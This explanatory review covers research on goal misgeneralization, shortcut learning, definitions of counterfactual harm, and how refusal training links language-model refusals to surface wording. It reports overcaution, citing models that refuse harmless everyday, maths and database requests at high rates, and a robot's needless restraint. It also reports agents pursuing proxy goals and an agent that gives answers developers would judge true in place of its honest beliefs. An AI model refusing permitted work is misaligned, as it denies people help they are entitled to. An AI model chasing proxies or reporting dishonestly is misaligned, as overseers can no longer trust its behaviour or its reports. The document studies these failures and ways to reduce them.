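A larger test suggests that 2% is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the stand-in called for different behaviour. Cheese usually lay in a corner in one game and on a dish in another, and in the third the agent had to collect keys to open chests. With standard training, agents pursued the stand-in unless levels where the two goals differed made up at least about 10% of training in two of the games, or about 1% in the dish game.

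Rare exceptions have little effect because little reward depends on them. If a perfect score is 1 and the exceptions make up a share α of training levels, following the stand-in everywhere lowers the average score by at most α. If α is 1%, training that stops slightly short of a perfect score can easily leave that loss uncorrected.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that seek out levels with high regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's actual score. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods show it more of those levels. In the corner game, all the methods worked even when only 1% of the original levels were exceptions. The designer doesn't have to know what the stand-in is, but the methods need a good estimate of the best possible score. In the keys game, one version with a poor estimate did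 worse than standard training. The methods also need some exceptions to start from, or a way to create them.

### Following a guide that is always wrong

In CoinRun, the agent gets no sign that it has made a mistake until the level fails to end. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that got such signs repeatedly but did not change its behaviour. It had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order that changed every episode. It got a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe the rewards it had received.

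During training, an expert bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order, although it sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. Nobody rewarded the agent for following the bot, but following it was an easy way to find the right order.

The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and accumulated penalties, and over 100 test runs it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The penalties gave it enough information to change course, but no guide had ever misled it in training, so it had never had a reason to stop following one.

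This failure is more informative than the CoinRun one in one respect, because the people who trained the agent were not trying to produce it. The shift was not adversarial, since the anti-expert gained nothing from being followed, but the failure suggests that anyone who could replace the guide could mislead such an agent. The agent's original developers proposed training it with a wider range of guides so that it would learn which ones to copy.

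### Colour or shape

Sometimes two features of the same object both predict reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently because it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a possible flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects and simplified the maze, their first agent still preferred the gem. They then trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

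The preference depended partly on how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. When the researchers offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. Agents that relied on the red channel would barely have detected a green line, while those that relied on the green channel would have detected both objects. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary and could change with the random seed. The channel does not fully explain the preference, however. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

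Among 512 agents trained in the same way to find a white line, but with different random seeds, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Someone who trains a single agent could get this exception and be unable to tell from its training score.

In the most recent large test, shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the original result. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined one of four shapes with one of three colours. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the rest trained on two in sequence. The test used every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

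Brown and Young attribute this to the type of neural network they used, which other researchers have found to favour shape. But the agents that preferred yellow gems used the same type, so the particular objects and colours probably matter too. There seems to be no general rule about whether agents learn colour or shape first. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so it is hard to separate the effect of the history from luck in any single case.

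The agents' choices were nonetheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents had never seen two objects in the same maze during training, so they had not been trained to rank objects.

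Agents trained to seek one object and then another also kept a preference for features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agents learned less about the new object's other feature. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore leave some of the wrong one in place.

### Choosing partners by colour

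In the next experiment, the marker belongs to other agents, as in the tag models. Statistical discrimination is economists' term for judging a person by a visible trait that has correlated in the past with something that matters but can't be observed. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to study when learning agents do this.

Six players cross a river in two-seat boats to reach apples on the other side. Each player in a boat can paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. A flailing player has only a 10% chance of moving the boat and makes a partner who is paddling lose half a point. Two paddlers do best, so players benefit from choosing a partner who will paddle.

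Every player is purple or teal and wears a small badge that identifies it for one episode. Players can see each other's color and badge before they choose a boat, but neither shows how a player will row. An agent can learn that only by rowing with the player or watching it row with others.

The researchers trained each learner among 20 bots, of which ten always cooperated by paddling and ten always flailed. Ten were purple and ten were teal. Across 11 communities, only the link between colour and behaviour varied. At one extreme all the purple bots paddled and all the teal bots flailed, and at the other the reverse was true. In the middle community, colour did not predict behaviour. Episodes lasted two or eight races.

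Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also calculated how much different ways of choosing a partner should earn over k races. In the table, R is the payoff when both partners cooperate, S is the payoff for cooperating with a partner who doesn't, and ρ is the chance that the first partner cooperates. The last two columns use the researchers' example values, R = 3, S = 0 and ρ = 0.5.

| How the agent chooses | Total payoff | Two races | Eight races |
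|---|---|---|---|
| By colour alone | k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S) | 3 | 12 |
| By colour, but leaves partners who don't cooperate | kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)^k)(R − S) | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| By colour at first, then by watching how everyone rows | (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Knows from the start who cooperates | kR | 6 | 24 |

Over eight races, an agent that goes by colour alone earns half the maximum. Leaving bad partners recovers most of the difference.

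For the test, each learner played 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour had no connection with their behaviour. The researchers counted how often it shared a boat with each kind of bot and calculated a discrimination index:

D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

PC is the number of times the learner rowed with a purple cooperator, TD is the number of times it rowed with a teal defector (a bot that flails), and so on. The first two terms measure choice by colour, and the last two measure choice by behaviour. An agent that chose only by colour would score between about 28 and 48, and one that chose at random would score between −10 and 10.

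The index rose roughly in line with the strength of the link between colour and behaviour in training. Learners from communities without a link scored slightly below zero in the last race, while some from the most biased communities scored close to the maximum. The researchers had expected a sudden jump, because in the mathematical model an agent should exploit even a weak link fully. They suggest that the learners were hedging, since each episode included only five of the 20 bots and a weak link often failed to hold among them. Because the index rose gradually, even a partial reduction in training bias helps.

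Memory and longer episodes also reduced discrimination. In eight-race episodes, the average index rose from 8.7 in the first race to 13.2 in the last for agents without memory, but fell from 6.8 to 4.6 for agents with memory. In two-race episodes, both groups started at about 17.8, and the index then rose to 21.4 for agents without memory and fell to 14.1 for those with it.

None of these measures eliminated the problem. Even the more advanced of the two learning algorithms, with memory and eight races, did not reliably ignore colour. Agents with memory could have remembered good partners by their badges, but overall the learners behaved most like the first row of the table, rejecting cooperators of the wrong colour and getting into boats with defectors of the right colour.

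### Penalties for harming marked agents

Most of these experiments study what an agent pursues or whom it chooses, whereas a harm restraint concerns what it avoids. A direct test would penalise an agent during training for harming marked objects or other agents, then change the marking. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the case that learned harm restraints fail in the same way rests on an analogy with learned goals.

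*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairly close example of restraint that depends on a surface cue. Its agents gathered berries and could zap each other with a beam. Zapping an ordinary player cost the attacker 20 points and the victim 35. But a player that ate a forbidden berry appeared in a different colour to the others, and zapping a player marked this way earned the attacker a net 15 points. Agents therefore had a reason to attack only marked players.

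In one version, only a poisonous berry marked the player who ate it. In another, a harmless berry also left the mark, and attackers could not tell from it which berry a player had eaten. This extra taboo helped agents learn to punish violations and obey the rules. However, each population trained under a single set of rules, so no agent had to cope with a mark whose meaning changed.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a set of test environments based on the video game Doom. In one task, the agent fires rockets at fast-moving targets and receives a penalty if it harms neutral units nearby. It aims to score as highly as possible while keeping the total penalty below a limit. This task would be a good setting for the missing experiment, in which researchers would swap the appearance of targets and neutral units after training and count how many neutral units the agent hit.

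The analogy is plausible because a penalty is a negative reward. If a feature is present whenever the agent is penalized, avoiding that feature works as well in training as avoiding the harm. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on teaching robots, gives the example of people who show a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot might learn to avoid laptops instead of learning to keep liquids away from things that water can damage. It could then carry coffee over a phone (missed harm) and refuse to put a dry book next to a laptop (false restraint). This example is an illustration, not a measured result.

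An unnecessary restraint may be harder for an agent to unlearn than a mistaken goal. An agent that harms something during training incurs a penalty and can learn from it, but one that holds back needlessly gets no such signal because it never finds out what would have happened if it had acted.

A precaution can outlast the danger. In another game by Shah and colleagues, agents collected apples for reward, lost points when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. Some agents trained only in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced monster-free periods and adapted well. Collecting shields is self-protection rather than restraint, so this is only indirect evidence, but it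 does show that an agent's own success can naturally shift its conditions away from those it trained in.

### Asking for help when unsure

Since designers can't foresee every change, an agent could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They gave a mentor to an agent that had learned to run to the end of the level. The mentor, a second agent trained with coins in random places, chose the next move whenever the first agent asked for help.

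The researchers tried five rules for when the agent should ask the mentor, all based on how unsure it was about its next move. Under one rule, it asked when the probability of its most likely move fell below a threshold taken from training. The agent did better under all five rules than with no mentor, even when it seldom asked. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

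Trinh and colleagues next used a program that detects unusual observations. It worked better than the five rules, especially when applied to the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. But asking the mentor at random moments worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than the five rules, probably because many of the random requests came early, before the agent had passed the coin. The researchers compared methods that asked equally often and didn't account for the mentor's time.

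To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods. One received the game image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. They conclude that the agent's internal state probably didn't represent the coin at all.

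That would explain why the agent became uncertain too late. The end of the level had not moved, so an agent heading there had no reason for doubt until it arrived and nothing happened. Asking for help when unsure should work better when the cue an agent relies on disappears than when the cue stays in place and the goal it marked moves.

Shah and colleagues also discuss training several models that all do well in training and asking a person whenever they disagree. This doesn't require any single model to be uncertain, but requiring unanimity can lead to too many requests. It also works only if the models have learned different things. It might suit the mazes with coloured lines, where agents varied with the random seed. In CoinRun, agents trained with different seeds consistently ran to the end of the level, so they would mostly have agreed and a person would seldom have been consulted.

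## Why good behaviour in training does not show what was learned

If every harmful example in training carries a certain cue and no harmless example does, a rule that detects the harm and a rule that detects the cue give the same answer on every training example. Both get a perfect score, so the score does not show which one a model has learned. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. More examples of the same kind don't help, and neither does a test on examples held back from the same source.

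In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a "shortcut" if it does well in training and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned position. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. When several rules fit the training data equally well, the one a model learns therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

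Geirhos and colleagues also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia there to make its predictions.

Arbitrary choices in training can also determine which rule a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models from the same training process that had equal test scores but behaved differently in use. The agents that chose between gems and lines also behaved differently depending on the random seed.

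Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather, and its developers have readings for temperature and rainfall but not for sunshine. An agent that reports what it believes and an agent that gives whatever answer the developers would judge true can earn the same reward throughout training. Honest agents could still be the usual result, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee.

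### A model with two features

Suppose a guard model gives each request a score based on two features. The harm feature s is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The cue feature c is k for harmful requests in training and 0 for harmless ones, so k measures how prominent the cue is compared with the harm. (A real model cannot observe harm directly, so s stands for a reliable reading of the whole request.)

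score = w_s × s + w_c × c

Training should produce a score of 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Harmless requests score 0 whatever the weights are, so the only requirement is

w_s + k × w_c = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights meet this condition. With k = 3, the model could rely entirely on harm (w_s = 1, w_c = 0), entirely on the cue (w_s = 0, w_c = 1/3), or on any mixture in between.

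The solution with the smallest weights, measured by w_s² + w_c², is w_s = 1/(1 + k²) and w_c = k/(1 + k²). On a harmful training example, harm contributes 1/(1 + k²) to the score and the cue contributes k²/(1 + k²).

| Prominence of the cue (k) | Contribution of harm | Contribution of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The cue gains so much because a larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same score. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) explains this for linear models in general.

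Training can arrive at small weights without an explicit requirement to keep them small. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. When both weights start at zero, each step changes w_c by k times as much as it changes w_s, which leads to exactly this solution. *Direction Matters* (2020) sets out the general result that if a linear regression has many perfect solutions, gradient descent finds the one closest to its starting point.

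Now suppose that k is 3 and the guard model blocks anything that scores above 0.5.

| Request | s | c | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the cue | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | Blocked |
| Harmless, without the cue | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | Allowed |
| Harmful, without the cue | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Allowed (missed harm) |
| Harmless, with the cue | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | Blocked (false restraint) |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of request, and the model handles both perfectly. Harm raises the score by only 0.1, which is far too little to reach the threshold. Showing that a model can detect harm therefore does not show that harm determines what it does.

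Several weak cues can have the same effect as one prominent cue. If nine cues of size 1 always accompany the harm, the harm and the nine cues each get a weight of 0.1, so the cues together again supply 90% of the score.

The 90% is not an estimate for any real model. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), some simple networks with more than one layer can favour a small sum of absolute weights instead of a small sum of squares, depending on the size of their initial weights. In this example, the score would then depend entirely on the cue. Measuring how much actual language models depend on wording requires experiments that reword harmful requests.

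### Which features networks prefer

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the right answer from how easily a model can extract it, which they call availability. They built artificial data with two features and made one more available by scaling it up, much as k does here. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough scaling, they did so even when it was less reliable. In one test, the less reliable feature was right 85% of the time but scaled up 64-fold, and deeper networks relied on it more.

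Linear models were almost unbiased in these experiments, unlike in the guard-model example, because the two features in Hermann and colleagues' data were noisy and sometimes disagreed. One linear rule then fits the data better than all others, and scaling a feature up just makes its weight smaller. A linear model goes wrong in this way only when different rules fit the data equally well, but a nonlinear network, the kind nearly all modern AI systems use, can go wrong without such a tie.

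Similar preferences appear with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds shown against different backgrounds. The more closely background and bird type were linked in training, the more mistakes the networks made on birds with the wrong background. This effect was much larger than for a statistically ideal classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour reduced the effect.

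When two features both predict the label perfectly, training may also weaken a network's representation of the one it doesn't use. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks learned to classify images that had two such features, for example colour and shape. Afterwards, one feature was always much easier to recover from the network's internal activity than the other. In some cases, the less recoverable feature was harder to recover than before training.

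*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies the idea of shortcuts to refusals by reasoning models, with trigger words and formatting as the cues.

### Examples that separate harm from the cue

Training can separate the two features if some examples contain only one of them. If the guard model's training data includes a harmless request that contains the cue, fitting that example requires 3 × w_c = 0, so the cue's weight must be 0 and the whole score must come from harm. A harmful request without the cue leads to the same solution. Either kind of example is enough in this linear model, but a more flexible model could memorise the exceptions and keep using the cue everywhere else, so it is safer to include many varied examples of both kinds.

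Training can be very slow to correct a model's reliance on a cue when harmless requests containing that cue are rare. Suppose there is one such request for every 100 harmful requests, and training minimises the squared error. Gradient descent quickly reaches weights that fit the harmful requests, but then corrects the balance between the weights on harm and on the cue about 1,100 times more slowly. Training that stops when the average error looks small will probably stop too early. In maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, rare exceptions likewise often failed to correct the wrong goal.

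*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result for a small nonlinear network. The correct answer depends on two features together, just as a hall light depends on the switches at both ends. A single extra feature serves as the cue. The network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, little error remains to drive further learning, so learning of the true rule stays suppressed.

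If the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger, the network gets almost all ordinary examples right and almost all exceptions wrong. This happens even when it has enough data that it would have learned the true rule had the cue been absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule if the share of exceptions stays constant. However, the cue remains in a separate part of the network.

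Separating examples can only cover changes that somebody has thought of. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how two agents that behave the same way in training can behave differently after an unforeseen change, even if both understand the training environment perfectly. Its example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B. Some patients then start taking another drug that alters their blood pressure. One model of how the disease works implies that 20% of these patients will do well on A and 80% on B, while another implies 80% on A and 40% on B. Both models fit the training data exactly, so nobody can tell from the system's behaviour in training which treatment it will choose for these patients.

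Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that something has changed but not how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any decision it might make. Observing a competent agent in several different environments narrows the possibilities.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

The guard model already had a harm feature, but a designer has to define harm before training can penalise it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that outcomes alone are not enough to define harm.

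In a hypothetical example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it.

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing its outcome with the outcome of a default action, such as giving no treatment or following standard clinical practice:

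harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

Utility measures how good the outcome is for the person affected. Benefit is defined in the same way as harm, but with the two utilities swapped, so benefit minus harm equals the average improvement over the default. If the default is no treatment and only survival matters, the two treatments compare as follows.

| | Survive | Saved by treatment (benefit) | Killed by treatment (harm) | Improvement over no treatment |
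|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty proportional to expected harm from the agent's utility, which would make it choose treatment 1.

Their main theorem concerns what they call factual objectives, which score an agent only on the situation, its action and the outcome. Ordinary rewards and human ratings of what happened are both factual objectives. The theorem states that for every factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective can mean choosing a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if an alternative is at least as good for the person on average and causes less expected harm.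 The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, and none of these can have a worst outcome as good as another's best.

Suppose, in a variation on the two-treatment example, that the designers know treatment 2 kills people. They add an extra penalty for deaths that follow it, and the agent learns to choose treatment 1. Conditions then change so that the two treatments swap effects. Survival is still 80% with both, so the new data look just like the old. The retrained agent keeps choosing treatment 1, which now kills 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived. This happens because the penalty depended on which treatment the agent gave, which was only a cue for harm.

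### How far the theorem reaches

Richens and colleagues prove that a harmful change exists for every factual objective, but not that such changes are common. They construct artificial worlds in which each action leads to either its best or its worst possible outcome and all actions have the same expected utility. They then adjust how much harm an action does without altering any outcome statistics.

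For an agent that simply maximises the person's utility, the result depends on an exact tie. If treatment 1 saved one more patient in a thousand than treatment 2, this agent would choose treatment 1, and no other option would be as good. The example with the extra penalty is less fragile, because the penalty would still outweigh small differences in survival. Neither example shows how often an agent would meet such a change in practice.

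The theorem also concerns what harm is, not how an agent recognises whom it might harm. In the proof, the agent observes its situation correctly, but the effects of its actions change. When a silverfish takes on an ant colony's scent, an ant's bite does as much damage as before, but the ant no longer recognises the silverfish as an intruder. An agent with a perfect definition of harm could make the same mistake. The theorem therefore does not prove that restraints based on cues will fail, and the two-feature guard model matches them more closely.

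Comparing outcomes with a default matters most when people might have been harmed anyway, as is often true of patients. If the victim would certainly have been fine otherwise, the harm equals the loss that occurs, and an ordinary penalty can measure it.

### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues illustrate their approach with aripiprazole as a treatment for schizoaffective disorder. They use an existing statistical model, based on several randomised trials, that predicts how much symptoms improve at each dose. Harm is the expected amount by which a patient does worse on the drug than on a zero dose.

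A dose of 19.3 mg a day has the greatest average effect. If harm is weighted 100 times as heavily as an equal improvement, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A still lower dose, about 16.3 mg according to the model's parameters, reduces expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

The 90% is a large cut in a very small quantity. At 19.3 mg, the same parameters imply an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points, with around 0.4% of patients worse off than if untreated. Harm is so small that it needs a heavy weight to change the dose noticeably. The calculation counts only symptoms, not side effects, which may be a stronger reason to prefer a lower dose.

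The example also includes a factual objective that looks cautious. It subtracts a penalty for variation in outcomes from the average effect, and under the original conditions it too favours lower doses. Richens and colleagues then suppose that symptoms vary widely among untreated patients and vary less as the dose rises. They report that the objective now selects a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest average effect. However, a different assumption about how the same patient's outcomes at different doses are related can reverse which dose is more harmful.

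### Objections to the definition

A trial cannot reveal that relationship, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. For each of the two imaginary treatments, survival figures alone show only that harm lies between 0% and 20%. We know the true values, 0% and 10%, because we know how each treatment works. An agent trained to avoid counterfactual harm would need that knowledge too, or have to work with a range.

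Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, also argue that the idea can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. This is a problem for anyone who compares treatments in pairs and counts the patients who do worse. It doesn't directly affect the proposal by Richens and colleagues, which measures the size of each loss and gives every action a single score as long as the default stays the same. But it shows that a lot can depend on the choice of default.

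Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which always gives a consistent ranking and which trials can estimate. In their example, with outcomes scored from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. The drawback is that this approach also rates the two imaginary treatments as equally good, even though one of them kills patients who would have lived.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action. They describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines and the doctor did so, the definition by Richens and colleagues implies that the doctor did no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead count an action as harmful only if it caused an outcome worse than a default level of well-being. Richens and colleagues reply that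 this definition sometimes classes harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute when doses and outcomes vary continuously, as in the dosing model.

Both definitions leave the designer to choose a default. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This arguably harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but it does not in a country where nobody expects one.

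## How safety training ties refusal to wording

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse by fine-tuning it on two sets of examples. One set pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the other pairs harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

loss = α × Σ l(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) × Σ l(harmless request, answer)

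Each l is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response in the example. A refusal with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the sum, and one with a probability of 99% adds about 0.01. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. At α = 0.2, a harmful example counts a quarter as much as a harmless one. At α = 1, only the harmful examples count.

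The formula does not mark which part of a harmful request makes it harmful. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Apart from the deception, the request contains a polite opening and an ordinary task, making a video. Training makes refusal more likely in response to the whole request, including those two parts.

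Extending the two-feature guard model from earlier to three features shows the effect. Suppose the features are the opening, the task and the deception, each of size 1, and the model adds up their weights to get a refusal score. Training finds the smallest weights that give the fake testimonial request a score of 1 and harmless training requests a score of 0. The model refuses anything that scores above 0.5. The last column shows how it would score a harmless request for help making a video.

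| Training examples | Weight of opening | Weight of task | Weight of deception | Score of harmless video request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Plus a harmless request with the same opening | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Plus a harmless request with the same opening and task | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

General-purpose harmless data mostly have the same effect as the data in the middle row. They include many polite requests, so the opening loses its weight, but few requests to make a video, so the task keeps half of the score. The deception gets the whole score only after the model has been trained on an answered request that contains both harmless parts.

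### Harmless counterparts of harmful requests

Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers. To isolate these triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm with as few changes as possible. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o also answered it. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely.

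GPT-4o then rephrased each counterpart three times, moving further from it each time. The closest version changed only the wording, the next could drop one element, and the furthest could drop anything. In the filing cabinet example, the furthest version was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that someone had already altered to rarely refuse. This table shows how often it refused the harmless requests.

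| Harmless request | Before fine-tuning | Harmful examples only (α = 1) | Harmless examples mixed in (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of a training request | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Same content, different words | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| May drop one element | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| May drop any element | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The α = 1 column is weak evidence for refusal triggers. Every example in that training run ended in a refusal, so a model could have fitted the data by refusing everything. The last column is more informative because that model was also trained on thousands of answered harmless requests. It still refused most of the counterparts, but refused them less often the less they resembled the harmful originals.

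Rewording requests without changing their content lowered the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. The cue was therefore what the request was about, rather than a particular word such as "kill", as in the simplest cases.

Llama 2 showed a similar pattern under a variant of the training in which each refusal follows a few agreeable words. With α at 0.2, it refused 66.94% of the counterparts and 31.73% of the most distant rephrasings. Some of that difference existed before this training, when it refused 22.18% of the counterparts and 3.21% of the most distant rephrasings.

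Xue and colleagues also compared the internal activity of a fine-tuned Llama 2 on different requests. Ordinary questions that it refused produced activity closer to that of the refusal triggers than questions that it answered did. This fits their explanation, but the model also refused about 95% of the triggers, and the comparison used its activity at the end of each request, which probably already reflects the coming refusal. Two refused requests might therefore produce similar activity whatever they were about.

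### Training on matched examples

To address this cause, Xue and colleagues paired the harmless counterparts with helpful answers and used them as the harmless half of the training data. They compared these 248 matched examples with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca, a widely used collection of instructions and answers. The results for Llama 3 were as follows.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
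|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| Koala (everyday questions) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless but risky-sounding) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Harmful requests answered* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
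| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

With matched examples, the model answered 79% of everyday questions instead of 43%. It also answered 2 to 7 percentage points more of the harmful requests. That is a small loss of safety, especially since the comparison model refused nearly everything that sounded risky and so had little chance to answer anything harmful. Refusal stayed above its original level on all five harmless sets for this model, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings it below that level.

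The model trained on generic examples refused 96% of school mathematics problems. These problems have little in common with requests about fraud or burglary, so refusal triggers cannot be the whole explanation. Xue and colleagues point out that words like "inject" and "drop" are ordinary in database work but alarming elsewhere. This may explain the refusals of database queries, but not those of mathematics problems.

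A more likely explanation is that the harmful and harmless examples came from different collections. A model can then do well in training by learning to answer whatever resembles Alpaca and refuse everything else, much as the X-ray program learned to recognise hospitals. Harmless examples that match the harmful requests in subject and format would prevent this too.

Closeness to the harmful requests seems to matter. When the researchers trained on the more distant rephrasings instead, the model refused 55% to 60% of everyday questions, about as many as with the generic data. It also answered fewer harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, 3.5% to 4.2% instead of 8.0%.

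How much safety is lost depends on the training method. Under reinforcement learning, generic data already led to far fewer false refusals, with the model refusing 6.7% of everyday questions. Matched examples lowered this to 4.4%, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. Refusals fell more on OR-Bench-Hard, from 98.5% to 57.1%.

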